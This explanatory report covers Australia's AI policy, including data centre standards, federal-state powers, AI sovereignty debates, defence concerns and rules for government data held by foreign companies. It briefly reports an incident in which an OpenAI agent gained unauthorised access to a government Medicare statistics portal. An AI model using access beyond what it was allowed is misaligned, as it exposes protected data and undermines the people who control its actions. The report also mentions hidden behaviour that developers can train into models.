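# Australia's AI policy and its dealings with foreign AI companies: investment, cyber security and sovereignty

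## How Australia came to its present AI policy

Australia's policy on artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the plans, laws and agreements through which its governments deal with the technology and the companies that build it. Those companies are mostly American. Australians use their products at work and at home, and the federal government has sought their investment, hoping they will build data centres and develop new models in Australia. It also wants to protect Australians' data, secure its own computer systems and keep some control over a technology that the country largely imports.

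In December 2025 the government published a national AI plan that relied on existing laws. By November 2026 it had promised mandatory standards for large data centres and for the training of AI models, along with a regulator able to penalise AI companies.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese explained the reasoning behind the bargain in *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney in July 2026. He argued that AI needs land, energy and computing power, and that Australia has plenty of the first two, which "means we can set the terms". He wanted to set them early, because companies that have already built have little reason to renegotiate. He also conceded that a government that tries to legislate for every risk may lose the investment altogether. Australia's bargaining power depends on what AI companies need and where they need it.

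### Models, weights and megawatts

The model behind a product such as ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers, called weights. To train a model, the developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through it and adjusts the weights a little at a time so that its predictions improve. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question.

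Chips that train a model together need very fast connections to one another, so developers concentrate training in a few enormous sites, which can be almost anywhere with enough power. Inference is easier to spread across many places. A user in Perth may get an answer from a computer in Sydney, Singapore or Oregon without knowing which. A country can therefore depend heavily on a model without hosting any of the computers that train or run it. Anyone with a model's weights and enough computers can run it without its maker's involvement. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models secret.

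A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Official advice to federal agencies, the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, uses almost the same definition: "the most advanced, cutting-edge AI models available". The models that fit this definition change every few months, so a law that applies to frontier companies will need a firmer one, such as a threshold of computing power.

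People in the industry measure a data centre's size in megawatts, a unit of electrical power, because power is usually what limits it. Operators replace the chips every few years but keep the grid connection. A current AI chip, with its share of the servers, networking and cooling, draws around 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, so a 100-megawatt data centre can run very roughly 50,000 to 65,000 of them. At full load all year, it would use 876 gigawatt-hours, about as much as 150,000 Australian households. This is why arguments about AI in Australia so often turn to electricity and water, where the federal government cannot act alone.

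### Who decides what

Australia's Constitution gives the federal Parliament power over a list of subjects, including copyright, corporations, telecommunications and overseas trade, and leaves most others, including land-use planning, to the six states. A company that wants to build a data centre therefore seeks permission from a state government or local council, and needs federal approval only where a federal law applies, for example if the project threatens a nationally protected species. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin called these approval pathways fragmented in *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026).

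The states compete for data centres as well as regulating them. Victoria's *Sustainable Data Centre Action Plan* (2026) sets requirements on location, new energy supply and drinking water, but it opens with a ministerial pitch to investors, who spent A$5.8 billion on data centres in the state in the previous year. Such competition worries the Productivity Commission, the federal government's economic adviser. Its *On AI, Australia is finally asking the right questions* supported a national approach, partly to stop any one state from seizing the benefits or avoiding the costs of data centres at the expense of the country as a whole.

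National Cabinet consists of the prime minister, the six state premiers and the chief ministers of the two mainland territories. It cannot pass laws, so each government must use its own powers to carry out what they agree. On 26 August 2026 National Cabinet agreed that the federal government would work with the states and territories on consistent mandatory standards for the energy, water and land that data centres use. Federal law is to "complement, not duplicate" the states' planning approvals, so the states keep them.

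The leaders agreed to have common standards but put off the question that divided them most, whether new AI data centres must run on renewable power. According to InDaily Queensland's *States win data centre renewables power play* (2026), Queensland and the Northern Territory had refused to accept such a rule, and Albanese did not rule out a more flexible approach. The trade publication W.Media's *Australia agrees national data centre framework, but energy rules remain open* (2026) also listed the question as unresolved. *Nine governments, one rulebook*, by Mansour, Webb and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Clayton Utz, described the outcome as a shared commitment of nine governments, which is a generous reading.

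Albanese admitted in his July speech that the federal government's response to AI had gone "issue-by-issue, sector by sector". His remedy was the Office of AI, in his own department. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* page gives it two main tasks: to design and legislate the new standards, and to "unlock AI training in Australia". The office that drafts the conditions for companies therefore also has to attract them. That could produce workable rules, since the drafters will know what investors can tolerate, or it could produce lenient ones.

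The office coordinates, and the other agencies keep their own powers. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote the national plan, and its ministers set up the AI Safety Institute. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Tim Ayres, the industry minister, and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for the digital economy, gave the institute the job of evaluating new AI capabilities, sharing information and supporting timely action on risks. The institute can test a model and warn ministers about it, but it has no enforcement powers, so it cannot fine the developer.

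Two bodies share most of the work on security. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) is the national cyber security and signals intelligence agency. It collects foreign intelligence and publishes the technical guidance on defending computer systems that Australian organisations treat as the baseline, including a list of basic protections called the Essential Eight. The Department of Home Affairs leads policy on AI and national security, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, and oversees the protective security rules for federal agencies. When Home Affairs issued its advice on frontier AI, it referred agencies to ASD's existing frameworks, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*.

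The Attorney-General's Department handles privacy law, including the current work to modernise the Privacy Act 1988, and runs the consultation on copyright and AI training. Under the Foreign Acquisitions and Takeovers Act 1975, the Treasurer can block certain foreign purchases of Australian land and businesses or attach conditions to them, with advice from the Foreign Investment Review Board. This may be the most direct federal power over a foreign AI company, because it already exists and the decision rests with one minister. But it applies only to investment, so a company that sells Australians access to a model running overseas, without buying anything in Australia, does not need the Treasurer's approval.

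In June 2026, an agent built by OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, got into a government health-data portal, exposing a weak point in this division of labour. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged the government's procedures sound for malicious attacks but unsuited to a novel event like this one. Agencies were unsure how new the incident was, so nobody considered its wider policy implications early on.

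### The National AI Plan

The federal government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. The plan has three goals, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Government response* to a Senate inquiry on AI counts three "pillars of action" under each. The law firm MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* lists them:

- Capture the opportunities: build smart infrastructure, back Australian AI capability and attract investment.
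- Spread the benefits: scale up the use of AI, support and train Australians, and improve public services.
- Keep Australians safe: reduce harms, promote responsible practices and work with other countries on global norms.

Each goal has its own supporters, and foreign AI companies matter to every goal. They would supply much of the investment and most of the models that Australians are to adopt, and the safety goal is in large part about their conduct. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025), ministers said they hoped AI would help close gaps in health, disability and aged care. For the foreseeable future, those services would run at least partly on foreign companies' models.

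The plan was mainly meant to attract investment, and the money announced around it gives some idea of this emphasis. Ayres said at the launch that the government had already catalysed private investments that "could scale up to more than $100 billion". CommBank's *Australia's National AI plan released by federal government* (2025) reported that the government had recently pledged A$29.9 million to establish the AI Safety Institute in 2026. The ratio between the two figures means little, because the first is private money that may not arrive and the second is public spending.

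The government also decided to rely on existing legislation, such as privacy and consumer law, and to drop its earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI. The legal scholars Goldenfein, Weatherall and Parker called dropping the proposal "a major reversal" in *Australia full speed ahead on AI train*. Within eight months the prime minister was promising mandatory rules again, though at first for data centres and AI training.

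### Timeline

- November 2019: The federal government published eight voluntary ethics principles for AI, including fairness, transparency and accountability.
- September 2024: The government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, with duties such as testing and human oversight.
- 2 December 2025: The government released the National AI Plan and abandoned the guardrails.
- March 2026: The government issued its Expectations for Data Centres and AI Infrastructure Developers. They are non-binding, as Telecompaper's *Australian government to introduce mandatory national standards for AI data centres* noted, and the mandatory standards would replace them.
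- 15 July 2026: Albanese gave the speech "AI in Australia's interests", opened the Office of AI and promised Australian Standards for AI. A media release of the same day by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, also titled *AI in Australia's interests*, described a single framework for large data centres and AI training.
- 20 July 2026: The Australian Government set out its AI safety priorities for consumers. They include a digital duty of care, better privacy safeguards and consumer protections.
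- 20 August 2026: Parliament appointed a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a date recorded in Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).
- 26 August 2026: National Cabinet backed consistent standards for large data centres. The federal government said that it intended to legislate in early 2027 and to include conditions on AI training.
- 17 September 2026: The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure* announced a public consultation, open from 18 September to 9 October. One of its questions was how large a data centre must be before the rules apply.
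- 24 September 2026: OpenAI disclosed the June incident, in which its agent had gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the universal health insurance scheme. The government commissioned the rapid review that month.
- 10 November 2026: The government released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. Albanese announced mandatory safeguards for AI developers and a regulator to enforce them, as Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported.

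*Five decisions that will define Australia's AI future*, by the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, placed the "decisive shift" from voluntary guidance to mandatory regulation at the July speech. That is right for data centres. But the consultation that followed, set out in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Getting it right* (2026), was about infrastructure and the conditions for training models in Australia, so it posed little risk to companies that neither built infrastructure nor trained models there.

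The November announcement went further. The new rules would apply to all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia, according to the Associated Press report in Deccan Chronicle, *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026). The July argument rested on land and power, while the November one rests on access to Australian customers, and Australia has a much smaller share of the world's customers than of its sunny, empty land. The rapid review still recommended that the government keep encouraging frontier companies to set up research, training and safety work in Australia, expressly to "maximise leverage" with them.

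In early December 2026 the mandatory rules are still proposals. The federal government intends to legislate the AI standards in early 2027, and the regulator needs an act of Parliament before it can penalise anyone. Until then the Expectations remain voluntary, general laws such as the Privacy Act apply as before, and projects go through the existing approvals one at a time. The Western Downs Digital Park is a Queensland data centre project backed by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. *Western Downs Data Centre Clears Federal Check, Council Next* (Sean, 2026) reported on 26 November that the project had cleared its federal check the day before and still needed a decision from the local council.

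## What sovereignty over AI can mean

If the Western Downs project goes ahead, Queensland will host a data centre backed by an American AI company. Whether that would make Australia more sovereign depends on what "sovereign" means, and people use the word differently.

Albanese warned in July against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies", according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. Lawyers at Corrs Chambers Westgarth, explaining the same speech, defined sovereign AI as Australia's capability to develop, control and operate AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce, "subject only to domestic law". Hardly any country could meet that standard, since even the United States depends on factories in Taiwan for most of its AI chips.

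One think tank wants to replace the term. The Tech Policy Design Institute's *Expanding AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (2026) lists uses that run from strategic self-reliance to cultural preservation, and criticises the habit of treating sovereignty as something a country either has or lacks. The institute prefers to score countries on 103 separate AI capabilities. For judging a deal with a foreign company, five questions cover most of the ground:

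- Location: where are the data and the machines? Police and inspectors can reach a machine in Australia, and it can keep working if the undersea cables fail.
- Legal reach: whose courts can compel the operator to hand over data? A company answers to its home country's courts wherever its servers stand, and an American law, the CLOUD Act, applies this principle to data that US companies store abroad.
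- Off switch: who can stop the system from working? It may be the operator, the model's developer or a government that can give either of them orders.
- Building: who can make the model, or change it? Training one from scratch is the hard part. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on narrower data, costs far less, but it requires the weights or the developer's cooperation.
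- Influence: who can affect the maker's decisions, such as what to test before a release, which customers to serve and which misuse to report to police?

### How the government uses the word

The National AI Plan promises "sovereign capability in AI" without defining it. The most concrete use of "sovereign" is in "sovereign AI for the public service", by which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources meant GovAI, a central hosting service where federal agencies can build their own AI tools on an Australian-based platform. The government controls that platform, but a platform of this kind can run foreign models, and their makers would still decide what happens to those models.

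The plan also describes CDC Data Centres, an Australian company, as a provider of "secure, sovereign digital infrastructure", and notes that about 47% of its ownership is linked to federal entities such as the Future Fund, the government's investment fund. Here "sovereign" refers to who owns the data centres. The plan says the government was only "considering the role of Australian-developed models", which might reflect local culture and language and reduce risks to data security. The plan separately commits the government to Indigenous data sovereignty, under which First Nations communities control data about their people, lands and knowledge. This is a claim by communities within Australia, and none of the five questions covers it.

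In September 2026 the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet issued a consultation paper on large data centres and AI training in Australia. Its subtitle, "Building AI infrastructure that works for Australia", is more about benefit than control, and the paper mainly concerns location, with influence second. Officials linked location to influence at the parliamentary inquiry into AI on 18 September. Cameron Gifford, a deputy secretary in the department, said the government wanted "access and influence" with companies that train models in Australia, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026). He gave law enforcement as an example, because talks with a company about dangerous misuse of its product would be much easier if the company had a presence in the country.

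### Four cases

The table shows these differences by applying the same questions to four cases: an American model that Australians reach over the internet, the same model in a Sydney data centre run by an American cloud company, a Chinese open-weight model on Australian-owned machines, and a model that Australians train themselves on imported chips. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download.

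| | US model over the internet | Same model in a US company's Sydney data centre | Chinese open-weight model, Australian machines | Australian-trained model, imported chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Often overseas | Australia | Australia | Australia |
| Legal reach | US courts; Australian courts where the company does business in Australia | Australian and US courts | Australian courts | Australian courts |
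| Off switch | Developer and US government | Developer, cloud company and US government | Australian operator | Australian operator |
| Building | Developer; customers can adjust it on the developer's terms | Developer; customers can adjust it on the developer's terms | Australians can modify it but could not have built it | Australians |
| Influence | Weak | Somewhat stronger, through conditions on investment | Almost none | Strong |

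Hosting an American model in Sydney keeps the data in Australia and may keep the service running through a cable failure, but the company can still withdraw the model and foreign courts can still make demands of the company. How much influence Australia gains depends on what it asked for when it approved the data centre.

The Chinese model gives an Australian operator a surprising degree of control. Once the operator has downloaded the weights, nobody in Beijing can delete them, and the data need never leave the operator's machines. But the model is hard to trust, because a developer can train in hidden behaviour that ordinary testing misses, and Chinese developers tune their models to follow the party line on subjects such as Taiwan. Australia also has no say in what the next version will be like.

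Open-weight models also tend to trail the best closed ones. A modest lag hardly matters for summarising case files, but it could matter a great deal for finding software flaws before an attacker does.

An American open-weight model is in effect a fifth case. It avoids the concern about Beijing's influence, and once an Australian operator has downloaded it, no one in the United States can switch it off.

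The Australian-trained model comes out best on every row, but it still depends on imported chips. If the United States banned chip exports, chips already in a Melbourne data centre would keep working. But operators replace them every few years, and a country that could not buy new ones would fall steadily behind.

### Defence and the off switch

Chris Crozier, the Department of Defence's chief AI and information officer, told the inquiry on 18 September that Defence was "very cautious" about AI tools in foreign countries. According to Information Age, he said the tools might leak information and someone outside Australia might control a kill switch. He said Defence could not rely on offshore technology "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off", and that it needed full capability above all when heading into a conflict. He wanted the computing power, the application, the data and the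 decision-making all in Australia.

Three months earlier, on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered restrictions on access to Anthropic's most capable models, and Anthropic complied the same evening. *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* (2026), published in The Strategist, the commentary site of the Canberra think tank the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes a suspension of foreign access. The Queensland University of Technology's *The US government can shut off access to AI at will* reports that the models became unavailable to everyone. Anthropic knew where its users were but not their citizenship, so it could not exclude only foreigners. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn’t try to build its own frontier AI. Here’s why*, the US government said it was worried that users could get around the models' safety guardrails, and it lifted the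 controls within weeks.

Which account is right affects how likely another such order is. If an order aimed at foreigners also takes a product away from Americans, Washington has a reason not to issue one. That deterrent would disappear once companies could check users' citizenship, and they now have a reason to develop those checks.

Crozier worries that access to AI could be switched off, but his remedy mostly concerns where the AI is located, and the table shows that local hosting may not prevent a cutoff. The June order bound a company, so an American company running the same model in Sydney would also have had to consider it. Corrs Chambers Westgarth pointed to the legal basis, the US Export Administration Regulations, which set the terms on which people outside the United States can use certain models and leave customers who lose access with little or no recourse.

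To prevent its AI from being switched off from abroad, Defence would need a copy of the weights on machines it controls, software that runs without contacting the developer, and staff able to maintain both. These are demanding terms for companies whose main asset is the secrecy of their weights, though a military customer with secure facilities is more likely than most to get them. ASD, whose access to frontier models depends on a connection to the United States, has also asked for models hosted in Australia.

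### The argument for an Australian model

People who want Australia to own a model point to June, when a foreign government cut off access without warning. Within days, The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* argued that governments already have the means to restrict access and can use them quickly and with global effect. Opponents can fairly reply that the controls were short-lived and that an ally embarrassed by them may be slower to try again, but this is less reassuring in a war or a serious trade dispute.

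Once AI runs payments, grid control and government services, losing it would do far more harm than losing a chatbot, but only if agencies build those systems without a fallback. Agencies have some choice about that. They could require critical systems to work with more than one model, and keep a downloaded open-weight model ready as a spare.

The 1 July article in The Strategist argues that Australia could make do with a model some way behind those of the American labs. It contrasts "a cut-off that inconveniences you and one that incapacitates you", and says such a model would leave Australia facing the first kind rather than the second. The best reply, from the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney, is that performance matters most in national security, where the newest model has a real edge in tasks like finding malware or supporting troops. A home-grown model would therefore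 be a decent backup for a welfare office but a poor one for a cyber defence team.

France is the usual example when people ask whether Australia could build its own AI models. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded the French company Mistral in 2023, and within two years it was Europe's most valuable AI company. In December 2025 the French armed forces ministry signed an agreement for Mistral to supply AI across the defence establishment, on condition that everything ran on French-controlled infrastructure and no data left the country. Under The Strategist's plan, which borrows from this, the Australian government would take a cornerstone stake in an Australian developer, large enough to keep its model weights and decisions onshore, and become its main customer. Agencies with the most sensitive data would have to use the developer's AI. Foreign companies building data centres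 would reserve a guaranteed share of their computing power for Australian use.

The article does not put a price on any of this, though the French programme around Mistral has a target of €109 billion. The other figures in circulation measure different things:

- The cost of training one frontier model will pass US$1 billion by 2027, according to a forecast that the United States Studies Centre cited.
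- A frontier project shared among American allies would cost roughly $500 billion over four years, and about $100 billion more for every six months of delay. Tom Reed reported this estimate in a podcast summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. The guest who made it doubted that the project would happen.
- The federal government's existing funding for AI and related work comes to a little over A$460 million, most of it research grants, according to the National AI Plan.

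The gap between the first two is so wide because a single training run is a small part of what a lab must spend to stay at the frontier. It also has to buy the chips, build the data centres, pay scarce researchers and run many experiments that fail, and then do it again for the next model. Australia's A$460 million would not cover even the single run. A less ambitious Australian model would cost much less, but France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have all put money into domestic AI, and by mid-2026 none had a model comparable to the leading American or Chinese ones.

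Technology firms and AI experts nonetheless told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that Australia should build its own capability from the ground up and not rely solely on American companies training models there (Hendry, 2026, *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*). They wanted the government to buy from local firms even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements, which limit how far governments can favour their own suppliers. These witnesses would gain from such contracts, so it is worth asking what the government would be buying, though their interest is no reason to dismiss them. The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering, which does not have the same commercial interest, made a similar complaint on the day the plan came out. Its *National AI Plan a starting point for sovereign capability; decisive action needed* (2025) faulted the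 plan for not committing enough investment to Australian skills or new AI industries.

The projects in the plan are more modest than a national model. Besides GovAI, they include the National Reconstruction Fund Corporation's January 2025 purchase of a A$32 million stake in Harrison.ai, a Sydney company whose software reads medical scans. Anyone training a large general model in Australia would also need a lawful way to use copyright material, which is partly why The Strategist's *Australia’s copyright framework is a sovereign AI decision* argues for a collective licensing scheme.

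Open-weight models weaken the argument for training an Australian model from scratch more than either side tends to admit. If the aim is a model that no foreign government can turn off, Australia can already download one, tune it on Australian data and run it on Australian machines. This would not give Australia a developer it trusts or a workforce that knows how to build the next model, and foreign companies may stop publishing their weights. Those are decent reasons to fund a local developer, but they would justify a smaller programme than the rhetoric about foreign governments turning models off implies.

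### The argument for managed dependence

The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, published in August 2026, starts instead from Australia's dependence on American firms. It argues that because only the United States and China build frontier AI, an American ally like Australia cannot spend or legislate its way out of this dependence, so sovereignty has to mean getting good terms. The report recommends that Canberra negotiate with the US government, the AI labs and the data centre companies for the same access as American domestic users, and for reliable inference within Australia for sensitive work. The more American business relies on Australia, the harder it would be politically to cut Australia off.

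A country can run a capable open-weight model without anyone's permission. But for tasks that need the very best models, an American ally has to choose between American models and less capable ones.

Parity with American users is an odd goal for Australia after June, because Americans lost access too if the QUT account is correct. In mid-2026 the White House was also controlling access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, beginning with a small number of approved American organisations. Dean Ball, who had advised on the Trump administration's AI strategy, expected an informal licensing regime "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power". Under that regime, a promise of equal treatment would leave Australians as uncertain of their access as Americans. Australia needs to negotiate for notice before a cut-off, a defined list of uses that keep running, and someone in Washington who is obliged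 to answer when it calls.

The United States Studies Centre's earlier article makes more specific requests. It proposes priority access for trusted allies, or tiers in which only security agencies and vetted organisations get the most powerful models. Independent experts would evaluate jailbroken models so that governments could block particular uses based on evidence, instead of blocking a whole model on suspicion. Australia's AI Safety Institute could do some of that testing, which would give Australia a small practical role in decisions that Washington now makes alone.

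The managed dependence report concedes that Australia's assets do not yet give it enough bargaining power. Several writers think training data centres could supply it. The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options* argues that Australia should take "a commanding place in AI development". Open Forum's *In search of sovereign AI capability* compares the idea with Pine Gap, the joint intelligence base near Alice Springs, where Australia's location gives it a share of the intelligence that American technology collects. The article also suggests writing commitments into foreign investment approvals.

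The comparison with Pine Gap makes the data centres look more important than they are. The base is useful because of its location, while developers can train a model almost anywhere with enough power. A trained model is also a file, so the company can copy it to Oregon and run it there, leaving Australia to host the machines for the next round of training. The machines are worth having as leverage, especially while power is scarce in the United States, but the time to get promises from a company is before it builds, as Albanese argued in July.

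Other proposals consider several parts of the AI supply chain. *Australia doesn't need to win the AI race*, published by the Lowy Institute, a Sydney foreign policy think tank, advises countries to become world-class somewhere in that chain, from energy and chips to specialised applications. The United States Studies Centre names critical minerals, data centres and specialised datasets as Australia's best candidates. Minerals look less promising once processing is taken into account, and privacy and copyright law restrict the use of datasets.

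The sharpest objection to all this came in a June article in The Strategist, which argued that "agency that depends on bargaining is not sovereignty" and called it managed dependency. The August report took nearly the same phrase as its title, but meant it as advice. Much of the disagreement is about what "sovereignty" means. Judged by the five questions, managed dependence meets the test of location and gives Australia some influence. It also makes a foreign government less likely to cut off access, though that government could still do so. The June article proposes deciding in which domains sovereignty is non-negotiable, and the two sides could agree on much of that. For example, a team hunting for malware should have the best American model available, while a payments system should be able to run for months on a worse one.

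### "Australian eyes only"

Even if Defence won generous terms, it could still face the question of what happens to a secret when a model learns from it, which its classification rules were not written for. Lowy Institute's *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds* examines this question for secrets marked AUSTEO ("Australian Eyes Only"), which are restricted to Australian personnel and so kept even from close allies.

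If Defence spent years fine-tuning an American model on AUSTEO intelligence, the model might become better than any earlier system at identifying an adversary's submarine. Defence could still easily mark the original files and lock them away, but the skill would be in the model's weights, and marking the files would not settle who controls that skill. The weights might run on a local server but derive from an American base model and depend on Anthropic for updates, with American law governing the next version. This scenario is plausible because Anthropic's agreement with the US Department of Defense already provides for prototypes fine-tuned on American defence data.

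Marking the tuned weights AUSTEO as well would be a partial fix, and is sensible anyway because models can sometimes reproduce passages they learned from. It works if Defence holds the weights. If the developer tunes the model on its own machines, Australia relies on a contract and on the security clearances of the developer's staff. Even a copy that Defence holds may be based on an American model, in which case Australia might need American permission to share it with a third country.

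The Lowy Institute article compares AI models with the F-35 fighter. A country that owns the jet must also reprogram it constantly to use it well, so Australia and Britain set up a laboratory in the United States to produce the aircraft's mission data. AI models go out of date much faster. Developers retire them, sometimes within months, and customers must move to a successor. Australia could negotiate perfect access to one model and find six months later that the capability it wanted was in the next one.

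Fine-tuning does not carry over to a different base model, so Defence would have to repeat it each time it changed models. Australia can keep the data, the tests and the people who know how to do the tuning without anyone's consent, and all of these can be used with the next model. The contract would need to give Defence the right to use each successor model and to keep running the old one after its developer retires it. Defence would not need to negotiate the right to keep running an open-weight model, though its submarine-detection system would fall a little further behind with each new release.

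## How Australian data held by foreign companies is protected

Most government data is far less secret than submarine intelligence, and American companies already hold a good deal of it. Suppose a federal agency uses an AI model to summarise patients' health records, and an American company runs the model in a Sydney data centre. The agency would have data residency, meaning that the records stay in a given country. But American courts could still order the company to release them, so the agency would not have data sovereignty, meaning that the records are subject to the law and control of one country alone.

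Five sets of Australian rules apply to this plan. They cover the agency's choice of AI tool, the company that hosts the data, personal information, the data centre's security and any foreign purchase of the centre. Different officials administer them, and the government was revising most of them in 2026.

### What an agency may put into an AI tool

The Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF) is the set of security rules that the Department of Home Affairs writes for federal agencies. Agencies label information by the damage a leak would do. Routine material is labelled OFFICIAL, and the higher labels are, in ascending order, OFFICIAL: Sensitive, PROTECTED, SECRET and TOP SECRET.

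Since October 2025, agencies have been allowed to use OFFICIAL information with generative AI under conditions set out in the Department of Home Affairs' *OFFICIAL Information Use with Generative Artificial Intelligence*. An agency must assess a supplier's risk of foreign ownership, control or influence before using its product, unless the product runs on a host that the government has certified or comes from OpenAI or Anthropic.

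Identifiable health records would normally be at least OFFICIAL: Sensitive, so this permission does not cover them. Staff may not put such material into public AI tools, according to the law firm Mallesons' *Not sensitive?*. The Department of Finance's internal guidance from March and April 2026 also bases the choice of tool on the data's classification, whatever the task (IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*). Our agency would need a private installation of the model that its own security officials had approved for sensitive records. Home Affairs was still discussing the rules for PROTECTED information with suppliers in late 2025, iTnews' *Home Affairs to unleash AI on sensitive government data* reported.

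The Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF) binds federal agencies, and applies to companies only through their contracts with those agencies. It does not apply to a state hospital or private clinic, even one that uses the same AI model as an agency for the same purpose.

### Who hosts it

Government agencies also have to know who owns and runs the machines that hold their data. Under the Hosting Certification Framework, Home Affairs certifies data centre and cloud companies after examining their ownership, management, operations and supply chains (Department of Home Affairs, *Hosting Certification Framework Invitation to Consultation*, 2025). The Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF) made the certification framework mandatory for agencies.

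A company with the highest certificate, "certified strategic", must let the government set conditions on its ownership and control. The government's 2019 hosting strategy had proposed calling this level "certified sovereign", but officials dropped "sovereign" after consultation, according to iTnews' *DTA spins up hosting certification regime*. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud business of the American company Amazon, was among the first four cloud providers to get the certificate, alongside Vault Cloud, Sliced Tech and AUCloud (iTnews' *Govt certifies first four 'strategic' cloud providers*).

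If a government agency used Anthropic's model through AWS in Sydney, the hosting certificate would cover AWS but not the model or its developer. It would show that the government knew who controlled the building and the servers. An American company with a certificate is still subject to American law.

Enforcement under the framework has also been limited. In July 2025 Home Affairs proposed periodic audits, better incident reporting and graduated sanctions, which suggests that it considered the existing arrangements inadequate. It then proposed a revised deed, the contract that certified companies sign. Home Affairs consulted on the deed for six weeks from April 2026 and invited only companies that already held certificates, according to Gliddon (2026) in *Government to strengthen security and governance rules for cloud, data hosting platforms*. The new edition of the PSPF, issued on 1 July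 2026, still referred to enabling "future reforms" to the framework.

### Sending personal information overseas

The Privacy Act 1988 applies to federal agencies and most larger businesses, and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner enforces it. Before an agency discloses personal information to someone overseas, Australian Privacy Principle 8 requires it to take reasonable steps to ensure that the recipient will not breach the Act's principles. If the recipient does something that would breach them, the law generally treats the agency as having done it.

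An agency is exempt from the duty if the recipient is subject to similar privacy law that the individual can enforce, or if the individual consents after a clear warning. A 2024 amendment also lets the government list countries whose protections it considers good enough for an exemption.

Australian Privacy Principle 8, which covers disclosure of personal information overseas, applies based on where the recipient is, regardless of its nationality. If a foreign company keeps an agency's records in Sydney and only staff in Australia can open them, the principle does not apply. If a support engineer in Seattle can read the records remotely, it probably does. An agency concerned about overseas disclosure should therefore ask who has remote access as well as where the data centre is.

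Wherever the records are held, the agency must also take reasonable steps to secure them, and its contract must hold the company to the same standards as the agency. The contract should specify whether the company may keep the records or train AI on them. If the records come from My Health Record, the national system of digital patient records, a separate law generally forbids the system's operators from taking them out of Australia.

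An exception in the Privacy Act limits Australia's sovereignty over data held overseas. An act that a company does outside Australia does not breach the Act's privacy principles if an applicable foreign law requires it. So if an American court orders the company to hand over records that it holds in the United States, neither the company nor the agency is liable under the Act for the disclosure. The law is less clear if an engineer in Seattle copies records from a server in Sydney, because it is arguable where the copying takes place.

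Parliament's 2024 changes also created a right to sue for serious invasions of privacy, which took effect in June 2025. Further privacy reform is part of the wider debate over whether AI needs new laws.

### The data centre as critical infrastructure

The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 (SOCI Act) covers assets such as power stations, ports and some data centres. Their operators must tell the government who owns them and report serious cyber incidents, and many must run a risk management program. The home affairs minister can direct an operator to do or stop doing something for security reasons. In a serious cyber incident, the government can, as a last resort, have the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) intervene in the operator's systems.

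A data centre or cloud service currently falls under the Act if it serves government or holds business-critical data for another piece of critical infrastructure. In the second case, the infrastructure's operator must notify the provider (Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's *SOCI Act 2018 for data storage and processing*). A provider might therefore not know the Act covers it until a customer tells it.

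Home Affairs proposed replacing this test in mid-2026, in a consultation that closed on 31 July. Under the Department of Home Affairs' *Streamlining and Modernising the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2026), a provider could qualify in any of four ways:

- Its shared data centre is large enough, with a suggested starting point of 1 megawatt of computing equipment.
- It sells data storage or processing on a large enough scale in Australia.
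- It holds a government hosting certificate.
- The minister designates it, because government depends on it and the other tests have missed it.

Commercial data centres typically run from about 15 megawatts to well over 100, so the size test would cover nearly all of them, but not a facility that its owner uses solely for its own purposes. An AI company that trained its own models in its own building might fall outside the size test, though it would probably meet the second test if it also sold Australians access to them. In her independent review of the Act, which the government tabled in March 2026, Jill Slay named AI infrastructure and services among the possible gaps.

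The company that hosts Australians' health records probably falls under the Act already because its customer is a government agency, and under the proposal it would qualify on several grounds. Being covered may add less protection than it seems, because some companies with hosting certificates are exempt from running a risk management program. The department asked whether that exemption should continue.

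The minister's power to give directions has been hard to use. The Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic security agency, must first issue an adverse security assessment of the company, and the minister must be satisfied that no other regulatory system could deal with the risk. The Department of Home Affairs' *Proposed amendments to the Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026) proposes that the minister need only obtain and consider ASIO's advice, and consider whether other regulators could deal with the risk better. The minister would still have to negotiate in good faith first, and a court could still review the decision.

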